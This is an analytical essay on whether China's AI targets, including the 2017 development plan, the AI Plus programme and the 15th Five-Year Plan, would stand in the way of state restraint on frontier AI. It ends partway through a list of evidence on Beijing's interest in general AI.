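# Whether China's AI development commitments stand in the way of restraint

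## What restraint would mean and how a plan could stand in its way

China's government has pursued public goals for artificial intelligence since 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in the field by 2030. In August 2025 it added AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy, society and government. Local governments help firms pay for computing power, and a long-running promise of steady economic growth underlies all of these policies. Chinese leaders have also begun to talk about AI as a danger. Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the state, urged safeguards at the White House in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In November he called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

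If Xi and his colleagues came to want slower progress in frontier models, could they achieve it, given what they have promised? Frontier models are the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached so far.

Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier for their restraint to matter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed models on public sale. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index of general capability, against 368 for the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag is longer in hacking and cyber defence, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, calculated that the best open-weight model,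 GLM-5.3 from the Chinese firm Z.ai, is six to seven months behind closed models. Neither comparison covers models that laboratories have not released, so the gap between the strongest Chinese and American systems could be larger or smaller.

### Four grades of restraint

Restraint means a deliberate state limit on frontier AI for safety reasons. That takes in measures of very different weight:

1. **Mandatory tests before release.** A developer must show that a model lacks certain dangerous abilities, such as helping with a serious cyberattack, and the state can refuse the release.
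2. **Limits on deployment.** The model exists, but the state restricts who may use it, for what purposes, or whether the developer may publish the weights.
3. **A cap or licence on large training runs.** Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of compute (computing power) without permission.
4. **A halt.** Training beyond a given level stops until the state lifts the ban.

China already has much of the system it would need to test AI models. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, developers must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services, and meet its standards before launch. The headline of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) puts the point strongly. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators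 target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had also started work on a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. These are ordinary product faults, quite different from the dangers that lead people to call for slowing frontier AI development.

It is hard to tell from outside how much testing for graver dangers goes on now. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests without publishing the results.

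Two recent measures come close to restraint on deployment. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory best known for its open models, published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that requires a separate approval before anyone can download a model the company has cleared for its own online service. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy, which the company can withdraw. In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster said the draft would cover transferring models abroad and installing them on foreign servers, but not foreigners' online access. The account also announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another developer, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing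 them overseas.

The draft controls seem intended to keep valuable technology in China. Some months earlier, officials had discussed curbs on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai on national security grounds, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The controls therefore don't count as restraint. Still, a government that can make its laboratories register an open release for export reasons could presumably use a similar process for safety reasons.

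A limit on training would be a bigger departure. The CAC's filing duty applies at launch, so it doesn't prevent a laboratory from training a model and using it in-house. To enforce a limit on training, regulators would have to know what is running in data centres across the country.

The grades of restraint also conflict with different commitments, so the commitments probably don't constrain every grade equally. A test that delays a release by a month would barely affect a goal for 2030. A halt would directly conflict with the ambition to lead the world in AI, though firms could still sell and install the models they already have.

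### The two meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety from accidents and security from deliberate harm. Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, and the English version used "AI safety and security". According to the China Media Project, the CAC's *anquan* standards of March 2025 list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body involved in drafting the standards, includes questions that test whether a model recognises how advocacy of human rights can threaten state power.

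Some of the 31 risks do match international lists. But a model could answer every political question correctly and still be very good at breaking into computer networks, so a strict *anquan* rule may not restrain frontier AI at all. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that officials have begun to use the term for the more drastic dangers as well. The term can also be used to argue against restraint. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of China's 2023 rules on generative AI "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" (in translation), phrasing common in Party circles.

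### Who decides, and how a plan reaches a province

The Party leadership sets the direction and the State Council turns it into national plans. Below them, ministries compete for the work. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the 2017 plan. The CAC became the dominant regulator from 2020, and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, gained influence alongside it. The Carnegie Endowment, which traced this history in mid-2025, points out that the CAC signed the July 2023 generative AI rules first and the NDRC second, ahead of five other bodies. In the Chinese system that order is a rough measure of influence, and it affects budgets and promotions. A regulator that wanted to restrain frontier AI would have to contend with a planning ministry whose main job is to promote growth.

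Plans gain detail as they move down this hierarchy. After 2017 the science ministry set up advisory committees and steered money towards research and applications, while provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and competed to offer subsidies. AI Plus began the same way. Before the State Council's programme of August 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described it as a "policy meme", with no plan of action and no division of duties among ministries. The north-eastern province of Liaoning had nevertheless set a target of an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, centred on Shenyang and Dalian.

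In this case, a slogan from the central government became a firm numerical target at lower levels. Something similar happened with data centres. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the 15th Five-Year Plan (the main planning document, for 2026 to 2030), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes local governments racing to build them to meet regional and national targets, often with little regard for power supply or demand. The State Council can quickly reword its own plan, but it would have a harder time undoing this construction.

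Schaefer also reads the new plan as an attempt to regain control, since it calls for coordinating where computing infrastructure goes. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the same collection, sees five-year plans as high-level guidance that leaves Beijing flexible about the means. The overbuilding of data centres is evidence that officials were too eager to obey a signal to expand, but it doesn't settle whether they would be slow to obey a signal to stop.

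### How a commitment could bind

Lock-in is a past commitment that makes restraint hard to enforce or likely to cause serious losses, even for leaders who want it. Leaders might order restraint and suffer those losses, or local officials might not carry out the order. A commitment could create these problems in four ways.

One way a plan could stand in the way of restraint is that the government would lose face by missing a public goal. When a government names the rank it will reach and the year, people at home and abroad can judge whether it fell short. This pressure is strongest when the goal is easy to measure. "World leader" is hard to measure, and China's leadership has a large say in how Chinese media report the result, so such a vague goal probably constrains the government less than its prominence suggests.

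Chip makers, data-centre operators, state funds and the laboratories themselves come to depend on AI spending. The Carnegie Endowment found that in early 2025, when venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half from a year earlier, state-owned enterprises and local governments led the adoption of DeepSeek's models despite billions of dollars in debt. Such groups can't veto a decision of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, but they can lobby for delays and exemptions. How hard they would fight depends on the grade of restraint, since a halt on new training would take much more business from a frontier laboratory than from a data centre that runs existing models for local factories.

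Officials' careers matter mostly for enforcement. If a mayor's promotion depends on investment and output, and the city's most prized company is an AI laboratory, the mayor has a reason to warn the laboratory before an inspection or accept its paperwork without reading it closely, and the central government may never find out.

Finally, some rules favour development. During the catch-up years after ChatGPT, the NDRC promoted a procedure that requires new regulations to be assessed for their economic effects, including their effect on business sentiment. This would put a costly safety rule at a disadvantage. The 15th Five-Year Plan also endorses "trigger-based regulation" for emerging industries. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in DigiChina's forum that under this approach regulators let a technology run and step in quickly once concrete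 risks appear. The approach suits harms that begin small and visible, but is poorly suited to a danger whose first clear instance might be a catastrophe. However, it also lets regulators intervene abruptly, which Zhang notes they have done before.

### Telling lock-in from unwillingness and rivalry

China could fail to restrain frontier AI for reasons other than lock-in. Its leaders may not want restraint, because they think the dangers are remote or the gains are worth the risk. Or they may want it in principle but fear that the United States would pull ahead. From outside, both cases look the same as lock-in, because the laboratories carry on in all three. Lock-in is the obstacle only if Beijing would act once the targets, subsidies and promotion criteria were removed and everything else stayed the same.

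Nobody can run that experiment, but the three explanations predict different things. If lock-in is the cause, there should be failed attempts at restraint, such as strict drafts that the planning ministry waters down, or central orders that the provinces with the most money in AI enforce least. If leaders are unwilling, there should be no such attempts, and even measures that barely affect the targets should be missing. The SemiAnalysis count offers some evidence here. Companies seldom publish safety results, and lock-in is a poor explanation for this because the state could order them to publish with almost no effect on any target.

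Fear of the United States should make Beijing's position move with the size of the gap and with what Washington does. The Carnegie Endowment's history fits this up to a point. It finds that Chinese leaders loosen their grip on technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. Until 2025, though, technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, so pressure for growth could explain the pattern just as well. The two came apart only when DeepSeek's R1 model restored confidence in the middle of a weak economy, which makes the years since then much more informative than the ones before. (The "grip" in this history is also largely political control of content, so it is an imperfect stand-in for restraint.)

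Statements by Chinese officials and close observers in September 2026 mostly suggest rivalry and an unwillingness to slow down. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) collected reactions after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the two countries to slow down together. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Many in China saw the proposal as another attempt to protect an American lead, like the limits on chip exports. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power. Triolo, however, said that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within days of the summit the two governments had agreed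 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

Chen and Triolo attributed Beijing's position to the contest with Washington and the early stage of the talks, and did not mention domestic targets. That omission is weak evidence against lock-in, because a government has little reason to advertise that its provinces might not obey it. A credible American offer to slow down would be a better test. If Beijing rejected the offer, or accepted it and then failed to deliver, fear of falling behind would be a much weaker explanation for its position. No such offer has been made, because President Trump has also rejected a slowdown.

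## The national AI targets for 2030 and how binding they are

China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017, which Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated in *Full Translation*. The plan has three steps, each with a target size for the AI industry, a target for China's standing in the world, and some goals for rules.

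| Deadline | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Standing | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion | In step with the advanced level worldwide | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion | Some technologies and applications lead the world | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI security |
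| 2030 | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Fuller laws, ethical norms and policies |

The core figures imply growth of about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20% a year from 2025 to 2030. The State Council set these targets five years before ChatGPT was released. It wanted breakthroughs by 2030 in fields such as brain-inspired and swarm intelligence, and its goals for that year include nothing specific about general-purpose models.

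Ministries set measurable targets for the first step. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published an action plan for 2018 to 2020, which Triolo and Kania (2018) translated into English in *Translation*. By 2020, face recognition was to be more than 90% accurate in complex moving scenes, machine translation between Chinese and English was to exceed 85% accuracy, and smart TVs were to make up more than 90% of the television market. The State Council set no comparable test for its goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation centre.

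The 2017 plan also has a section on safety, in which the State Council called for an early-warning system, supervision from algorithm design through to use, and a shared platform for testing AI products. It wanted evaluations of AI research to cover risk, uncertainty and interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why a system does what it does. An official could cite this section as it stands to justify mandatory tests before release. However, the section sets no numerical targets, and its main concerns were employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The plan's closest reference to the fear of losing control of AI may be "robot alienation", a phrase in another section's list of problems for international study. The heading above the plan's legal work refers to laws "that promote the development of AI".

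The State Council put a leading group on science and technology reform in charge of coordination and gave the daily work to a new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology. It asked for annual and mid-term evaluations and adjustments to the plan as the technology changed. The plan's chapter on implementation contains no penalty for missing a goal.

### A trillion yuan, five years early

China's core AI industry passed the plan's 2030 target in 2025. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, put its size that year at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the plan's goal for 2025. China Daily (2026) attributes the same figure to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under Li's ministry, which calculated that the industry had grown 40% in a year.

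When Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he used a different category from the 2017 plan's core AI industry. In the English version of his speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he said that the "core smart economy industries" were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. The Chinese version, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (习, 2026), uses the same category, *zhineng jingji hexin chanye*. The smart economy could easily be the wider of the two. *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reports an estimate by a second institute affiliated with the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development, which put the core industries of the smart economy at 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025 and forecast 12.6 trillion by 2030.

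Two institutes linked to one ministry published figures for the same year that differ by a factor of four. Ma's article adds to the confusion by treating "AI core sector" and "core industries for smart economy" as the same thing. Xi's "at least 1 trillion" fits either estimate. The passage of the 2017 plan that sets the goals doesn't specify which firms count as core and which as related. The question was still open nine years later, when *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Zhu, Geng and He, 2026) called for a decision on what the statistics should cover. The minister's figure is the best one to compare with the plan, because it at least uses the plan's own term. But a government that can choose between such different counts runs little risk of missing a target of this kind.

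The make-up of the industry matters more for restraint than its size. China Daily reports that applications account for 55% of the total and foundations such as computing infrastructure for 38%. That leaves about 7%, or roughly 84 billion yuan, for models and the software frameworks used to build them. If a halt on frontier training destroyed that whole segment and a quarter of the infrastructure business, the core industry would still be worth about 1 trillion yuan on 2025 figures, so the 2030 target would remain achievable even under the most severe grade of restraint. The affected firms and their investors would still suffer. Infrastructure grew by 59% in 2025, against 22% for applications, and investors who expect such growth to continue would lose far more than one year's sales suggest.

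### What the ambition to lead still requires

The 2017 plan's numerical target has been met, leaving mostly the ambition to lead. Its translators doubted from the start that this ambition was a precise commitment. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, contrasted the plan with the American Moon landing, which had one simple objective. He thought it looked more like a child's Christmas list, with some passages included only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. But he warned against dismissing it, because officials had spent political capital on the text and would put considerable resources behind it.

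In the same analysis, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster questioned what it would mean for one country to lead in AI. A firm with the best Chinese-language system in the world may have nothing to sell in other languages, and different uses of AI depend on different data and skills. Beijing can therefore choose how to measure its lead. On Raschka's figures, it could already claim first place in open-weight models. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, also sets a more modest goal for science and technology in general. It aims for a "leading or co-leading position" in more fields, according to the translation published as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

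None of this would satisfy a leader who wants China to actually have the most capable models, but such a leader would resist a halt even without the 2017 plan.

The 2017 plan's ambition to lead is a much stronger argument against China restraining itself alone than against its joining other countries in restraint, because it is a goal about rank rather than size. If China alone stopped training frontier models, it would fall further behind the United States. If both countries stopped at once, China would stay second, so the ambition is still an argument against a freeze at today's levels. It is a much weaker argument against a ceiling somewhat above the present frontier, because Chinese laboratories could keep advancing until they reached it and drew level with American ones.

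### Anticipatory and binding targets

The Five-Year Plans rank their targets more clearly. Since the 11th plan, for 2006 to 2010, the numbers in the main table have been labeled anticipatory or binding. An anticipatory target is one the state expects and encourages but does not hold officials strictly to. A binding target is one that governments must meet, and their superiors assess them on the result.

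The labels "binding" and "anticipatory" come from a style of planning that developed after China stopped directing the output of individual factories. *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012* (Heilmann and Melton, 2013) describes the modern plan as a continuous cycle of consultation, local trials, review and revision, which the Party ties to the assessment of its officials. *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026) finds that the plans have become more regular but less prescriptive since 1979. In such a system, planners mainly use a missed anticipatory target to inform the next round of planning.

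The 15th plan keeps the distinction between binding and anticipatory indicators. In the last chapter, according to the EUCLERA translation, the government commits to breaking down the binding indicators, which concern public services, the environment and security, and assigning responsibility for them. For indicators on industrial development, it promises only to create favourable conditions. The main table has 20 indicators, eight of them binding, and none mentions AI. The list below gives the three anticipatory indicators on innovation, followed by all eight binding ones.

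| Indicator | 2025 | 2030 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core digital industries, share of GDP | 10.5% (2024) | 12.5% | Anticipatory |
| Growth of research and development spending | 9.1% | over 7% a year | Anticipatory |
| High-value invention patents per 10,000 people | 16 | over 22 | Anticipatory |
| Average schooling of the working-age population | 11.3 years | 11.7 years | Binding |
| Cut in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP over five years | 17.7% | 17% | Binding |
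| Non-fossil share of energy use | 21.7% | 25% | Binding |
| Fine particles in city air (micrograms per cubic metre) | 28 | under 27 | Binding |
| Surface water of good quality | 80% | 85% | Binding |
| Forest cover | 25.1% (2024) | 25.8% | Binding |
| Grain production capacity | 695 million tonnes | about 725 million tonnes | Binding |
| Energy production capacity (coal equivalent) | 5.13 billion tonnes | 5.8 billion tonnes | Binding |

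GDP growth is anticipatory too. The indicator closest to AI is the share of core digital industries in GDP. For that share to rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030, the sector must grow about 3% a year faster than GDP, since (12.5 ÷ 10.5)^(1/6) is about 1.03. If GDP grows by 5% a year, the sector needs about 8%, and if GDP grows by 4%, it needs about 7%.

That target looks well within reach. The previous plan's target for 2025 was 10%, according to China Briefing, and the sector had passed it by 2024. The sector also has many sources of growth apart from AI. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) puts the sector's value added (its output less the inputs it buys from others) at 14.09 trillion yuan for 2024. Businesses that apply digital technology produced 44% of this, and manufacturers of digital products another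 34%.

Frontier models are a very small part of such a total. Even if the whole 84 billion yuan for models and frameworks counted as value added, which overstates it, the segment would amount to about 0.06% of GDP. If it grew by 40% a year until 2030 in an economy growing by 5%, it would reach about a quarter of a percent of GDP, while the target is a rise of two percentage points. A halt would also reduce sales of chips and data-centre services, and rule out some applications that need better models than today's. Those losses are hard to estimate and could be several times larger than the direct one. But Beijing could absorb a good part of them and still come close to the target, which it has told officials to treat as an expectation.

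### The energy target of 2006 to 2010

A binding target can make officials do things they would not otherwise consider. In the 11th Five-Year Plan, the government committed to cutting energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP, by about 20% between 2005 and 2010. It gave each province a quota, and from 2007 provincial leaders who failed their assessment could lose awards and promotions regardless of their record on economic growth.

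Progress was slow at first. Then the stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis revived steel, cement and other heavy industries, and energy intensity rose slightly in the first half of 2010. With months left in the period, local governments began cutting off electricity. They shut factories for days at a time, and in Anping county, in the northern province of Hebei, the cuts reached homes, traffic lights and a hospital. Many factories kept running on diesel generators, which helped cause a diesel shortage that autumn. Officially, China's energy intensity fell by 19.1% over the period.

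Those officials sacrificed output, which they are supposed to care about most, to meet a target that their superiors had made binding. The AI industry has no binding growth target, but if it did, a mayor might go to similar lengths to shield a laboratory from a safety rule. The case suggests that binding targets could even work in favour of restraint, since Beijing could in principle set provinces a binding limit on large training runs and expect a vigorous response. There would probably be some evasion too. The diesel generators lowered the electricity figures without saving fuel, and a laboratory could similarly split a training run among several data centres to keep each part below the limit.

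Binding targets are not always met. The 14th plan, for 2021 to 2025, had a binding target of cutting carbon dioxide per unit of GDP by 18%, but the actual cut was 17.7%, according to China Briefing. The government still declared in the new plan that it had accomplished the old plan's main objectives, and it set the next target at 17%. The central leadership seems to face almost no consequences for narrowly missing even a binding target. Provincial officials are in a weaker position because their superiors judge whether they have met their targets.

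### How Beijing could change the plans

A law has governed the Five-Year Plans since 12 March 2026. Under articles 20 and 21, a published plan can be changed only if the State Council proposes the change after an evaluation, the Party's central leadership agrees, and the legislature's standing committee then approves it (Wei, *Law on National Development Plans*, 2026). Tong Weidong, of the legislature's legal staff, told CGTN (2026) that the law would ensure the plans' continuity. According to China Policy's *National Development Planning Law*, Zhou Guangquan, a senior legislator, argued that changes of personnel or short economic cycles should not easily shift long-term priorities.

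This adds some lock-in, mostly for officials below the top leadership. Article 26 requires ministries and regions to make policies that fit the industrial direction of the national plan. If the CAC alone drafted a strict limit on training, the NDRC could object that it contradicted the plan. Article 34 also requires the authorities to treat a region's or department's record in carrying out the plan as an important reference when they judge its work. China Policy's *Two Sessions* reports that Zhou described a strict hierarchy meant to curb local deviation.

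The Party leadership is in a different position, because its consent is the decisive step in the procedure. In *What to look out for at this year's meeting of China's legislature*, Wei expected the law to set out the Party's authority over planning in detail. If the Politburo wanted restraint, it could start with the mid-term evaluation that the law requires, which should fall around 2028, or ask for an earlier one. It might not need to amend anything, since no indicator in the table depends on frontier training. Article 35 provides for punishing officials who abuse their power or neglect their duties in planning work, which would hardly describe an official who obeyed a central order to stop.

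The 2017 plan is even easier to change. The law covers only the Five-Year Plans, so the State Council could revise its AI plan with a new notice, and the plan's implementation chapter already calls for adjustments.

### Xi's endorsement

There is a good argument that officials take these labels less seriously than the discussion above assumes. A Chinese official's future depends on superiors, whose own futures ultimately depend on Xi. If Xi personally praises AI, it may matter very little that a table calls some digital indicator anticipatory. In Shanghai, he called AI a new engine of world economic growth and spoke of a "rare, historic opportunity". The preview of the legislature's meeting to which Wei contributed also quotes Xi urging the country to "seize the window of opportunity", and notes how often the word "accelerate" appears in the Party's recommendations for the 15th plan.

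An endorsement like this could bind officials in ways that a numerical target can't, because there is no point at which they have fulfilled it, whereas the trillion yuan target has been met. It also discourages them from reporting bad news. A ministry that thought a new model too dangerous to release would have to tell Xi that something he has publicly championed needs to slow down, and it might prefer to wait for more evidence.

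The argument's weak point is that Xi's endorsement binds everyone except Xi. He can change his emphasis in a single speech, and he has left himself room to do so. In Shanghai he also said that AI must always remain under human control, and towards the end of the Chinese text he argues that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against losing control of it. He could present a limit on frontier training as one of those measures. Officials who have to act before then have more reason to favour growth over caution. The passage on growth included a figure of a trillion yuan, which a mayor can try to add to. On safety, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans but gave no number, and a mayor who acts cautiously cannot show a superior that doing so prevented an accident.

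## The AI Plus adoption targets and whether they require frontier models

The AI Plus programme gives officials newer and more specific measurable targets than the 2017 plan did. The State Council issued it in August 2025 as "opinions", a type of document that sets a direction and leaves most of the detail to ministries and provinces. The opinions, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Together these include almost everything, from crop breeding and factory design to tutoring, elder care and public security.

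The programme aims for the penetration rate of "new generation" smart terminals and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Terminals here are devices such as phones, computers, connected cars, home appliances and robots. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The State Council set no numerical target for 2035, saying only that China will have fully entered a new stage of the "intelligent economy and smart society".

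A penetration rate is the share of a group that has adopted a technology, and the State Council didn't say which group it meant. The Chinese text refers to the adoption rate of smart terminals, agents "and the like", which could mean a share of people, firms, devices in use or devices sold. The choice could determine whether the target is met. In July 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, said that shipments of AI phones, AI computers and similar devices had passed 100 million in 2025. Wang expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026, according to *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%* (朱 and 张, 2026). Suppose that people keep a phone for four years and that AI phones make up 10%, 30%, 55% and 75% of sales from 2024 to 2027. The government would then meet its 2027 target if it counted sales, but AI phones would be only about 43% of the phones in use.

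Officials also have some say over what counts as a smart terminal. In 2026 the industry ministry and other departments launched a national standard that defines and grades the intelligence of AI terminals, according to the China Center for Information Industry Development (赛迪研究院). The target would be easier to meet if terminals with lower grades counted toward it.

The State Council put the NDRC in charge of coordinating the programme and told regions and departments to adapt the work to local conditions. It set no quotas for provinces and no penalties, and neither adoption target is among the indicators of the 15th Five-Year Plan. The 2027 target still stands, though. CCTV Finance, part of the state broadcaster, repeated it in October 2026.

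### What the state promised to supply

The opinions also contain eight supporting measures, covering models, data, compute, tools for building applications, open source, talent, funding and law, and security. Several would help a frontier laboratory as much as a factory automating its inspections. The State Council wants more work on basic theory, new model architectures, exploration of several technical routes and more efficient training. It also wants better AI chips and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which are useful for training very large models, and it promises long-term state capital and public procurement.

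A laboratory that opposed a halt could cite these passages to the NDRC. But they set no amounts or deadlines, so Beijing could suspend large training runs for a time without breaking any commitment in them.

The measure on open source conflicts more directly with restraint. The State Council wants internationally influential open-source projects, and it encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to them. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would work against this policy, even if it didn't restrict the models' Chinese users. The measure on models, however, includes a system for assessing what models can do, which regulators could extend to dangerous abilities.

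### From a national target to a factory

Ministries have since written plans for their own sectors. Eight bodies issued the one for manufacturing, which they completed in December 2025. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) came first in the list of signatories and the CAC second, so the regulator that would probably run any system of restraint has put its name to an adoption drive. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) has these goals for 2027:

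- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing
- specialised models for every industrial sector
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical uses of AI for factories to copy
- 1,000 benchmark enterprises
- two or three globally influential companies that dominate their "ecosystems"

Most of these goals are about quantity, and China could reach them with the models it has. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai already make general-purpose models, but too few factories use them in depth. Officials choose the benchmark enterprises themselves. The ministry also plans to assess the maturity of manufacturers' AI use, send teams of experts to industrial parks, and promote small and lightweight models that suit a particular machine or production line.

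Parts of the plan do aim at the frontier. MIIT wants breakthroughs in high-end training chips, and new laboratories to study brain-inspired intelligence and world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. It also wants the scale and "enabling capabilities" of China's core AI technologies to rank among the highest in the world by 2027. Like the 2017 plan's goal, this one is about rank, but its deadline is earlier and its measure is vaguer.

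The energy sector's plan is more modest. *Implementation Opinions*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists uses such as predicting when equipment will fail, matching renewable supply to demand, and replacing people in dangerous mining and drilling jobs. In November 2026 the NDRC promised to produce more detailed plans for key industries and a guide to classifying uses of AI, according to Yicai, a financial news outlet. The NDRC will give priority to mining, work at height and disaster relief.

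### What the 80% figure measures

In July 2026 Wang said that the overall penetration rate of AI in key industries had passed 80%. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) repeated the NDRC figure on 1 December. The 80% measures AI use in those industries, while China's 2027 target concerns terminals and agents, so the figure doesn't show that China met the target a year early. The Chinese terms also differ. Wang used *shentoulü*, roughly how far something has seeped in, while the State Council used *pujilü*, how widespread it has become.

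Neither report of the 80% figure lists the key industries or explains how much AI a firm must use to count. Other official figures are much lower. Industry minister Li Lecheng gave one for large industrial firms in March, according to RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026), and the state newspaper Economic Daily published several more on 3 December.

| What officials counted | Figure | Date |
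|---|---|---|
| Overall penetration of AI in key industries | over 80% | July 2026 |
| Large industrial enterprises that have adopted AI | over 30% | End of 2025 |
| Larger manufacturers that use AI | over 30% | September 2026 |
| Adoption of AI in key uses at larger manufacturers | 34.2% | First half of 2026 |
| Larger manufacturers that use large models | 10.6% | September 2026 |
| People who use generative AI | over 700 million | First half of 2026 |

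Manufacturing is surely a key industry, so a rate of over 80% is hard to reconcile with a rate of about a third among larger manufacturers. Perhaps other industries raise the average, or perhaps the NDRC counts any firm that has tried a single tool. Either way, the 80% figure is poor evidence of how close China is to its target.

The 10.6% figure is more useful for judging what China would give up through restraint. Nearly nine in ten of the larger manufacturers don't yet use a large model, and they could spend years catching up with what existing models can do. Adoption of agents probably has further to go than adoption of devices. Wang reported just over 20 million visits a month to AI office agents, while more than 700 million people, about half the population, use generative AI of some kind. Visits are not the same as users, and office work is only one use for agents, but the difference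 is very large.

### Adoption or general AI

Beijing clearly wants AI in its factories and phones, but outside analysts disagree about whether it has also committed itself to general AI (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. A limit on frontier training would do little to hinder AI Plus if the program is about spreading existing technology, but it would undermine a central aim if general AI is part of the same commitment.

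The State Council's opinions are the best evidence for the narrower reading, since they never name general AI in ten pages of translation. In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on "new quality productive forces", the Party's phrase for growth led by technology. The item on AI Plus covers upgrading old industries and promoting connected cars, AI phones and humanoid robots. It also calls for breakthroughs in basic theory but doesn't mention general AI either. According to Southern Metropolis Daily, an NDRC official told reporters that the purpose was to integrate AI with the real economy, and warned local governments against blind investment and chasing trends.

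Researchers close to the government describe the strategy in the same way. In Economic Daily, Li Shupin, of an institute under the industry ministry, contrasted an American path of fundamental breakthroughs with a Chinese one that starts from the needs of industry. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that Yang Chao, of the State Council's Development Research Center, thinks the main obstacles to wide use in manufacturing are strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost, rather than limits in large models.

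Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, thinks this reading misses half of the policy. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that Beijing's strategy has two inseparable pillars. Frontier breakthroughs would give China control of general AI, and wide use would bring the money and political support to pay for it. His evidence includes:

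- a research topic in the 2017 plan on mathematical models and theory for "general artificial intelligence"
- Xi's speech to the Politburo in 2018, which urged scientists to enter the uncharted zones of AI
- the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and two ministries backed from 2020
- Beijing's municipal measures of May 2023 on "exploring new paths toward AGI", and programmes in Anhui and Shanghai
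- the Politburo's session of April 2025, when Xi called for advances in basic theory as well as wide use

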